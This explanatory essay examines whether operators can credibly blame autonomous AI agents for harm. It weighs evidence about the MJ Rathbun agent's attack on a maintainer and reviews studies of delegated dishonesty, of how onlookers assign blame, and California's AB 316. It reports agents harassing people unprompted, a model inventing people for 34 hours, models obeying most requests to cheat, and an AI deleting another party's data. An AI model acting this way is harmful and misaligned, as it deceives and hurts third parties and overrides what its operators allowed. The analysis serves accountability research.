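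| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for "not instructed" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A long, unbroken record of activity | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The operator's denial | about 1 | about 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A third party's log with no order in it | 20 | 40 to 1 | about 98% |

An operator's denial adds almost no evidence, because guilty operators also deny giving the order. If 98% of innocent operators and 95% of guilty ones would deny it, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a denial raises the odds of innocence from 2 to 1 to only 2.06 to 1. An admission would be far more informative, since few innocent people would make one.

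The log has a high ratio because an operator who gave an order would have trouble keeping it out of the log. A ratio of 20 would be right if the order were absent from the log in all innocent cases and in only one in twenty guilty cases, perhaps because the operator had used another channel. The same log from the operator's own computer would deserve much less weight. If half of guilty operators could produce a convincing copy with the order removed, the ratio would fall to 2, and the final odds would be 4 to 1 instead of 40 to 1.

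A refusal to publish the logs is also evidence of guilt, though not strong evidence. The logs may contain the operator's emails and medical appointments, so innocent operators have reason to keep them private too. If 60% of innocent operators and 90% of guilty ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, and a refusal lowers the odds of innocence from 2 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1.

People will disagree about the prior odds. Someone who thinks most malfunction claims are lies might start at 1 to 4. The same evidence would take that person to 10 to 1, or about 91%, so good evidence can bring a sceptic and a neutral observer fairly close together. We have little data for choosing a starting point. AISI's figures come from security challenges, and Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure without trying to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody appears to have measured how often a consumer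 agent harasses someone unprompted.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and anyone who does it when they overlap will end up too confident. An operator's denial and a configuration file that the same operator chose to publish both depend on the operator's honesty, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The activity record and the provider's log also overlap, because both can show that software was running through the night.

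### MJ Rathbun's 59 hours

The record of MJ Rathbun's activity is fairly reliable for the period it covers. Shambaugh compiled it from public GitHub data, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him, and published the data for others to check. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours after this period began.

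Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is certainly strong evidence that software carried out most of the activity, because one person could hardly keep up that rhythm for two and a half days without sleep. An agent can persist for a long time in misconduct that nobody requested, as Mythos 5 did for 34 hours with no order to deceive anyone. But an agent ordered to attack could persist just as long and produce the same record.

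Suppose, for example, that a record like this one would appear in 60% of cases where an agent attacked unprompted, 60% of cases where an agent attacked on orders, and no cases where a person did everything by hand. If the last two explanations seemed equally likely at first, the record would appear in 30% of the cases on the "instructed" side. The likelihood ratio is then 60 to 30, or 2, as in the table. The ratio is above 1 only because the record rules out a person working by hand. The record doesn't help distinguish an unprompted agent from one with orders.

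The ratio should probably be lower than 2 in this case. The account openly belonged to an agent, so a person working by hand was never the most likely alternative, even though people had posed as agents on Moltbook. If that explanation initially made up only a fifth of the "instructed" side, the ratio would be 1.25, and a 50% probability would rise only to 56%.

The operator could have ordered the attack with one message in the first eight hours, or with an instruction at the start of the session to hit back at anyone who got in the way. Shambaugh acknowledges that the record doesn't rule this out. He also looked for a pattern in the times of day when the agent was active. But much of its activity was a response to other people, so he thought the results mostly reflected when American users were awake.

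The prompts from those first eight hours would be much better evidence, but they may be spread across several providers. Suppose one provider handled half the prompts and found no order from the operator among them. An order would have had about an even chance of going to another company, so the likelihood ratio would drop from 20 to about 1.9. Starting from 2 to 1, the odds would rise to 3.8 to 1, or 79%, instead of 98%. To get close to 98%, an investigator would need records from every provider the operator had used.

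While the operator was still unknown, Shambaugh asked whoever came forward to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. This was sensible, because anyone can claim to run a famous agent. But proof of ownership shows only who controls the account, and the owner could still be lying about the instructions they gave the agent.

### What the absence of an order leaves open

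This evidence mainly helps show whether the operator gave an order. An investigator could be 98% sure that the operator gave no order but less sure that the operator is blameless, because the operator may still have been careless or tolerated the harm.

AISI's case shows that even complete records can leave an operator open to blame for carelessness. Nobody ordered Mythos 5 to invent people, and AISI didn't tolerate it, since it stopped the runs within an hour of finding out. But the agents' misconduct went on between July 25 and 28, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. That is close to an admission of carelessness, even though AISI's claim that it never ordered the deception is about as well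 supported as such a claim can be.

The same goes for Boyd on a smaller scale. He didn't ask for 500 messages and acted once he saw them, but he had connected a new, little-tested program to his personal contacts. Whether that was careless depends on what a reasonable user would have known in January 2026, which can't be determined from a log of his prompts.

Showing that an operator was careless or tolerated the abuse requires other evidence, such as which accounts the agent could use, whether it needed approval to post, what warnings the operator had received and how often they checked on it. Some of this evidence is in the same files that might clear the operator of ordering the abuse. For example, a transcript may contain no instruction to insult anyone but show that the agent reported its first insult and that the operator read the report and told it to carry on.

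## Whether delegation makes people behave worse

An operator may have wanted the harm even if the transcript contains no instruction to cause it. People can sometimes get a result they want without asking for it, by giving an assistant a vague goal. Experiments on cheating for money show that many people do this when they can do it through a machine. It is much less certain that they would bully someone this way.

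### Older research on delegated wrongdoing

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off the guilt that would normally stop them from doing harm. They may hold someone else responsible, for example, or avoid thinking about the victim. An agent could make both easier, because the operator didn't write the insult and may never see the target's reaction. Distance from the victim seems to matter too. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a 1965 experiment by Stanley Milgram in which participants were less willing to obey an order to hurt someone when the victim was physically close.

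People can also delegate by choosing who will act for them. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber studied this with a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants who could pick someone to decide for them tended to pick whoever gave least, and donations fell without participants having to tell anyone to be stingy. An agent's operator can do something similar by picking a model that rarely refuses.

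*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (2021) applied this research to AI. It argued that AI might corrupt people most when it acts as their partner or delegate, because they could then profit from wrongdoing "while feeling good about themselves". Its three authors later helped test the idea.

### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Most used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty in which a participant sees a die roll and reports the number, earning one cent per point reported. Here everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported only sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier studies found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

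In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a simple program do it. The people with a program instructed it in one of three ways. In a second study of 801 people, those who had a program could choose whether to use it.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
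| Participant | Reported each roll | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Program, explicit rules | Said what to report for each of the six numbers | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Program, training data | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Program, high-level goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

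The last three rows for the second study cover only the people who chose to delegate. These people may already have differed from the rest, so the first study is better evidence that delegating caused the cheating. About half of people delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. People apparently didn't seek out the excuse that vague instructions gave them, though many used it once they had it.

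The dial clearly increased cheating, but 12 to 16% shouldn't be read as the share of people who are honest whenever they delegate. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. Some people who chose a middle setting may have been hedging or confused rather than dishonest. But at least a quarter of the participants turned the dial all the way to profit, about twice as many as chance would predict. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

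### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as liars. Participants who cheated by writing rules had to tell the program to, for instance, report a six whenever the die showed a one, while those with a dial only had to turn it towards profit. Cheaters who used the dial could truthfully say they had never told the machine to misreport a roll, much as an operator can truthfully say they never told an agent to insult anyone.

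This can't be the whole explanation, because about a quarter of people cheated even when they had to write out the rules, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected that. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than lying in several reports. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. They inferred the role of self-image from what people did and didn't measure it directly.

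Like the dial, an instruction to push back when necessary, such as the one in MJ Rathbun's configuration file, sets a direction and leaves the method to the agent. But the only way to earn more in the die-roll task was to misreport the rolls, so anyone who chose "maximize profit" very probably knew what would happen. Pushing back can mean disagreeing politely, so the instruction is much weaker evidence that its author wanted someone attacked. It would be stronger evidence if the operator had kept the instruction after seeing the agent respond to it by insulting people.

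A configuration file is also written in ordinary language, and instructions of that kind led to much less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a person and for a language model. They classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, close to the rate with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%. Either the writers were reluctant to admit what they had meant, or the readers saw dishonesty that wasn't there. The same problem arises when people argue over what an operator meant by a line in a configuration file, and they usually don't have the operator's honest classification to compare.

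The third study also found no evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than the person. In a later tax study, people did ask the model to cheat slightly more, telling it to declare an average of 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human helper. Most of the extra dishonesty therefore seems to come from delegating with vague instructions, not from a special willingness to misuse AI. Vague instructions might work just as well with a human assistant, although the assistant might refuse.

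### What people and models did with dishonest requests

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, researchers gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them. Both usually obeyed requests to be honest. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the human helpers complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. Easy access to agents could therefore more than double the amount of cheating, even if people asked for it no more often than before.

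The tax study gave a similar result with a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. When asked to hide all of the income, human helpers did so 26% of the time and GPT-4 did so 61% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also report that people and GPT-4 were equally likely to declare the full income, at 35%. Human helpers hid only part of it 39% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4. People often softened a dishonest request instead of refusing it. If that carries over to harassment, a person asked to write a vicious attack on a stranger might write something merely rude, while a model that agreed would be more likely to do exactly what it was asked.

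Three other models gave similar results in the die-roll task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then tried adding three kinds of warning:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity;
- a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest;
- a flat ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances.

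The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt, where a developer's standing instructions usually go, or at the end of the participant's own message. Any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the flat ban came at the end of the message. ChatGPT had written the general reminder by summarising the model developers' ethics statements. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the companies' "own language was not able to deter unethical requests".

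An operator could add a specific ban, but one who wants the abuse won't. The maker of the agent software could add bans automatically, but only for harms it anticipated. MJ Rathbun's file had a general rule against being an asshole, which is closer to the reminder about integrity than to a ban on writing about named people. The experiments don't show that a ban would have stopped the attack, because they tested warnings given alongside an explicit order to cheat, and the file contained no order to attack anyone.

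Two later papers build on these findings without rerunning the experiments, so the explanation about self-image still needs an independent test. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will probably increase as people use more artificial delegates, partly because developers design AI systems to please their users. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the experiments, but its model leaves out their proposed mechanism by assuming that delegating doesn't change how bad people feel about acting immorally.

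### How readily current models refuse

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are out of date. Lying about a die roll is also a poor guide to harassment, which model providers explicitly prohibit. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of tests for harmful requests to agents, quotes Anthropic's ban on using its models to coordinate the harassment of an individual or group. It also warns that models may resist misuse less well as agents than as chatbots, so a model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out as an agent.

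Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 handled 100% of election-related requests appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. The company also simulated longer conversations in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, using fake personas or deceptive amplification. In those, Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%.

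Those are high rates, but a determined operator can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts got through would be

P = 1 − rᵏ

where r is the share of attempts that the model handles appropriately. Ten attempts would give a chance of about 46% at 94%, and about 65% at 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one, but an operator can also learn from each refusal and reword the next request.

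Newer models are sometimes less strict than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models and was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. The safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved its responses, but an OpenClaw agent runs on its operator's instructions. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow standing instructions to state something false if it judged the harm to be low, which would help an operator who wants an agent to pose as a happy customer.

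The same document describes a test in which the model ran an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic used a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so the test measured whether the model could run a campaign, not whether it would refuse to. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

None of these figures measures harassment separately. A model might refuse nearly every request to threaten someone and still agree to write a "critical profile" of the same person. Anthropic found influence operations on its own service, which shows that refusals don't stop all misuse even when a provider is watching.

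### From cheating to bullying

Cheating in the die-roll task costs the researchers a few cents, and even the tax study had no individual victim. Bullying hurts a particular person, often intentionally. Someone who cheats for money benefits just as much when a machine does it, but an angry person may want to write the insult personally and see the target's reaction. Using an agent could make such a person feel less satisfied as well as less guilty.

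The effect of vague instructions probably does carry over to harassment. A person who would never type a cruel message might still tell an agent to "stand up for me" and avoid reading what it writes. Researchers have also suggested that people treat each other worse when an assistant acts for them. *The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) described how users could tell an assistant both what to do and which ethical standards to follow, in tasks such as negotiating or managing staff. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2023) argued that colleagues normally call out each other's bad behaviour, but do so less when they deal with each other through virtual assistants.

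The closest experiment on physical harm found no such effect. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants could order real, mildly painful electric shocks for another volunteer and earn five euro cents per shock. Each participant made 60 choices with a person pressing the button for them and 60 with a simple robot pressing it.

| | Person pressed the button | Robot pressed the button |
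|---|---|---|
| Shocks ordered out of 60, first study | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Shocks ordered out of 60, second study | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| Responsibility participants felt, first study | 81% | 82% |
| Responsibility participants felt, second study | 76% | 86% |

Participants ordered almost exactly as many shocks through the robot as through the person. In the second study, they felt more responsible when they used the robot, perhaps because they had nobody to share the blame with. They felt much less responsible, about 56% in both studies, when they were only passing on the experimenter's order. These results fit Bandura's idea that people hold others responsible when they can, but suggest that a machine that simply obeys may be hard to blame.

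Caspar and colleagues' participants had to order each shock explicitly, and the robot had no choices to make. An AI agent with a loose goal picks the target, the words and the moment, which gives its operator much more room to feel uninvolved. This was the difference that mattered most in the die-roll task. Participants also never pressed the shock button themselves, and the researchers' comparison with an earlier study in which people did was inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that replacing a person with an obedient machine makes little difference, but weak evidence about delegating to something that can make decisions.

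Distance from the victim is easier to test separately. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) asked students to operate a machine that they believed was crushing ladybugs, although it only made a noise. Half sat beside it and half watched by video from another room. The remote group felt less bad about the killing, averaging 5.1 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling against 5.9 for the others, but they didn't kill significantly more insects (about 7.0 of the ten, against 6.4). An earlier study with the same machine found more killing at a distance but no clear difference in feelings. Together the two studies suggest a modest effect at most. They also involved insects and a task that the experimenter had approved, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be when the victims are people.

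Katz and colleagues connect their result to online aggression, where the attacker often can't see the victim's face. This is already true when someone posts abuse by hand. An operator who uses an agent and doesn't read the replies is even further removed from the victim's reaction.

Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, people who delegated to artificial agents were more likely to contribute to a shared pot that the whole group needed. They also gave more after their group had failed. Setting an agent's behaviour in advance may lead people to think about their overall goals instead of reacting to the last thing someone did. The same could apply to quarrels. An operator who writes a polite configuration file while calm may send fewer angry replies than one who answers by hand.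 But an agent with a combative file would stay combative after its operator had calmed down.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people bully others more readily through an AI agent. An experiment could give participants a mildly insulting message from a stranger and randomly assign them to write the reply themselves, dictate it to an agent, or only set how forceful the agent should be. Independent readers would rate the replies without knowing who or what had written them. Participants would also need to predict the agent's reply before seeing it. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a cruel reply in the third group came from people using a vague setting to get the cruelty they wanted or from the agent going further than they expected.

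## Whom onlookers blame when an agent does harm

A malfunction claim helps an operator only if other people accept it as an excuse. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people to judge invented cases in which a person and an AI both played a part. The results suggest that the excuse partly works, since people blame a user much less if the AI chose to do the harm but still blame the user a good deal.

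### When the AI chose the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American adults. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lost millions of dollars.

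Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. They blamed the AI more, giving it an average of 78 and Brown 45, an effect size of 0.66 (the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between participants). They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the harm (80 against 42) and better able to foresee it (68 against 38).

In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

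| What Brown did | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| Mentioned political plans that needed money, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

When Brown ordered the crime, people blamed him far more than the AI, with an effect size of 0.96. When he made only a vague but harmless request, his blame fell by 37 points but stayed at about half the scale, which is a lot for such a request. Some of that drop may come from the wording, because only the first version called Brown "malicious". That version also gave Brown a criminal plan and the AI less freedom, so it's unclear which of these two changes mattered more.

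The last two rows show that people blamed Brown surprisingly similarly in the last version, where he asked for nothing, and the one before it. They may have disliked his wish to fund a political campaign, which appeared in all three versions, or felt that he had set the events in motion. If people judge real operators the same way, they may blame someone whose agent did something unforeseeable as much as someone who gave an agent a careless goal.

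Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that people blame whoever freely chose the harmful act. People also seem to think that humans choose more freely than machines. In a third experiment, the AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack the bank. Blame for the human averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Blame averaged 87 for a human who hacked the bank on the AI's orders and 47 for an AI that did so on a human's orders.

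People blamed the user less when the story included more parties. In the fourth experiment, the developer had skipped security tests, and ratings of the user fell even though the user had left the AI unsupervised, which gave people another reason to blame them. In the fifth, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. An OpenClaw operator can point to a similar division between the model and the agent software. But the researchers compared groups they had recruited separately, which is weaker evidence than random assignment. Splitting up the AI also did not similarly reduce blame for a user who had ordered the hack.

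### The same person beside an AI or a colleague

An AI's involvement can also increase a person's share of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI. An audit found that the team had done something wrong but didn't establish which member was at fault.

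Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members. The table gives the person's share out of 100. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within the groups.

| Experiment and harm | Participants | Whose share | Beside an AI | Beside a person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 302 | Participant's own | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
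| 2: falsified finances | 602 across both versions | An employee's | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | | An employee's | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | 296 | Participant's own | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | 601 across both versions | Participant's own | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
| 4: discrimination | | An employee's | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

Participants always gave the person a larger share of the responsibility when the person acted alongside an AI, even when they were judging themselves and had an obvious reason to blame the machine. In the second experiment, participants also rated the AI as less free to act independently, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But they gave those ratings after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

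These results are compatible with Carro and Lagnado's because the two studies made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared a user with an AI in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person beside an AI with a person beside a colleague. In the first loan experiment, participants kept 48 points for themselves and gave the AI 52, but beside a colleague they kept only 41. Someone can therefore blame an AI at least as much as its user and still blame the user more than they would if the assistant were human.

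Another difference is that Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the crime, whereas the loan stories left the cause open. When nobody knows who made a mistake, "it was my agent" probably excuses an operator less than "it was my assistant" would. But an operator accused of harassment usually wants to avoid admitting "I did it myself". Carro and Lagnado's study is closer to that situation because it compares a crime the AI was ordered to commit with one it committed without orders.

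The loan AI also had a fixed task, and Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to agents that take more initiative. If perceived freedom does drive the effect, people should put more of the blame on the agent itself when it picks its own targets and writes for days without instructions.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

People can blame an AI, its user and its maker at once, and blaming one need not excuse the others. But an AI has no money, so someone else has to pay any compensation. In a US civil case, jurors may have to divide fault into percentages, which help determine how much each party pays.

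Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits in which someone lost $100,000 after another person used an AI. Nobody in the lawsuits had intended the harm. In the case most like an agent malfunction, a restaurant owner gave an AI the password to a shared server and told it to fix a slow website. To free up space, the AI deleted records belonging to a neighbour's electronics shop. The neighbour sued both the restaurant owner and the company that had developed and deployed the AI.

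The researchers first taught the jurors three tests of legal fault: whether someone had been careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. The jurors then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI.

About 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in a quarter of all verdicts, and in 37% of those in the server case. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

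The jurors blamed the AI far less often than people did in the bank story, probably because they had studied legal tests, had only 100 points to share out and could blame a company instead. People's readiness to blame a machine on an open-ended scale may therefore be a poor guide to how they would vote on a jury.

In the next round, the researchers told jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to someone other than the company. Only the user's share grew in 31 of these verdicts, only the victim's in 23, and both in 17.

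Some of this is arithmetic, because everyone else's percentage rises if a juror removes the AI and keeps the other parties in the same proportions. After the researchers allowed for that, the user or the victim still gained extra fault in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The 73% figure is more relevant if one thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, and the 27% figure if one treats the AI like a party who can't pay, whose share the others take on in proportion to their own.

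### What a target could collect

In a case about a leaked book manuscript, three jurors all began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then reassigned the AI's share differently. The last two columns show what the victim could collect if the court reduced the $100,000 by the victim's share of the fault and each defendant paid only their own share.

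| | Victim | Company | User | Collected if both can pay | Collected if the user can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, any fault bars a victim from recovering damages, so the victim would get nothing in all three verdicts. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault. The company would then owe $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000, even if the user had no money.

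For a target, an operator nobody can identify is much like a user who can't pay. The target can't collect anything from that operator, even if it seems fair to shift fault there from the AI. The target would need a company to sue, and jurors may not find that company at fault. In two of the four cases, the company had not caused the harm, and among jurors who judged both, 88% of verdicts assigned the company no fault once the AI was removed from consideration. If the operator is unknown, the target would get nothing under any of these rules.

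Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. One objection is that jurors might invent fault for a rich company to make sure the victim gets paid. In a third round, the researchers tested this by explaining the payment rules to jurors and showing them a live calculation of who would owe what. When a rule had a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it if jurors had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 if they hadn't.

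Jurors whose changes in assigned fault crossed a cut-off didn't acknowledge the rule or the effect on the victim's compensation in their explanations. One of them, though, cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation. Such manipulation therefore seems possible but rare. The proposal would not address fault that jurors shift to the victim.

Targets of harassment are probably less likely to be blamed than these victims were. The researchers wrote every case so that the victim contributed to the harm, for example by ignoring advice to back up files, whereas Shambaugh had only rejected a code change. Still, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, so some onlookers may blame a target anyway.

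### The moral crumple zone

An operator may also get too much blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warned that the person nearest to an automated system may be blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone collapses to protect the driver, but Elish argued that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of its human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier filter problems and the control room's design made the operators' mistake much easier to make. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations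 that mention only their error.

Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen, since people gave the human a larger share of the blame beside an AI without any evidence that the human was more at fault. But the idea fits MJ Rathbun's operator poorly, because the operator chose the models, told the agent to reply without asking, and could have shut it down at any time. It would better fit an employee whose manager told them to watch over an agent that someone else had configured, and who had neither the time to read its posts nor permission to stop it.

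An AI's involvement can also reduce the blame people place on a human. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) asked 113 students to chat live with a partner and agree on who should get places in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and in some conversations refused to agree on anything. Students who used an ordinary messaging app gave this partner 83.5% of the responsibility for the failure. Students whose app suggested AI-written replies gave the partner 64% and the AI about 16%.

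Students put some of the blame for the argument on the AI, even though the partner never used any of its suggestions. The size of the shift is uncertain because each group had only 24 students, and those with the ordinary app had no third party to blame. Simply adding "AI" to the list may have drawn some of the responsibility away from the partner.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how labelling a message as AI-assisted affects readers' view of the sender. In the larger study, 280 people read an invented message from a friend called John and rated his warmth on a seven-point scale. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped write the message. When John blamed the reader for a failed event, his average rating was 4.2 with the label and 4.1 without it, which is not a significant difference. The groups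 of about 35 were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that AI help makes a hostile sender look better.

The label did lower John's rating when he apologised, from 5.8 to 4.8. An operator who lets the agent apologise for an attack may therefore get less credit than one who writes the apology personally. But John sent his message himself, and Khadpe and colleagues didn't test a message that an agent had written and sent without anyone reading it first.

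### An operator who may be lying

None of these experiments tested how people judge an anonymous operator whom they suspect of lying. In the bank story, investigators had already confirmed the facts, and participants read that Brown had not asked for a crime. Participants did not have to assess any excuses from the loan teams, and the jurors knew who the defendants were and that neither had intended the harm. At most, these results suggest how much a malfunction claim helps once people believe it.

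Carro and Lagnado's figures allow a rough guess at what happens when people are unsure. Suppose an onlooker puts the probability that the operator gave no order at p, and weighs the two possible levels of blame accordingly:

expected blame = p × 50 + (1 − p) × 87

If the odds that the agent had acted alone were even, the operator's blame would be about 69. At 75%, Shambaugh's estimate for MJ Rathbun, it would be about 59. Near-certainty would lower it only to about 50.

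Real people may not average like this. Some may withhold blame until they know more, while others may blame the operator more for what looks like a lie. The operator's anonymity may increase blame by looking like a sign of guilt, or reduce it by leaving people with only the agent to be angry at, especially if the agent has a name and a blog. Insults also differ from bank robbery, because onlookers may disagree about whether the target deserved them.

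The experiments also don't cover operators who learn of the harm and let the agent continue, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. No one has measured how much letting it continue adds to the blame from onlookers who believe the malfunction claim.

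## What the law makes of "the agent did it"

Under US law, whether an operator can blame the agent depends on the state of mind that the particular claim requires. Some claims require only carelessness, and an operator can be careless without ordering the agent to do what it did. Others require intent, and for those "I never told it to" may be a complete answer. California has also banned one version of the excuse.

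### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Civil Code section 1714.46. If a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue, as a defence, that it caused the harm autonomously.

Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent at home uses AI, so the law covers hobbyists as well as companies. It also covers a person who alters an open model to remove its refusals. The original version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) mentioned only defendants who developed or used AI.

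The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", stops an operator from arguing "the agent did it, so I'm not liable". A defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still show that another person or entity was at fault. For example, an operator can argue that nobody could have expected the post, that the target lost her job for another reason, or that the software's maker shipped a broken approval setting. The first of these arguments is very close to a claim that the malfunction was unforeseeable.

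Senators added part of that wording late, in an amendment on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the Senate's vote, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill. They feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even if it bore on causation or on someone else's fault.

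The analysis found no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. The only attempt it cited was by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. AB 316 therefore bars an argument that was already failing. The law may matter more in jury trials, since some mock jurors readily assigned part of the fault to an AI.

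No published decision appears to have applied AB 316 by early December 2026. It is unclear how the law applies to claims that require intent, because it preserves evidence about causation and foreseeability but doesn't mention state of mind. A court would probably still let an operator deny having intended the harm, because AB 316 removes a defence but the person suing must still prove each part of the claim.

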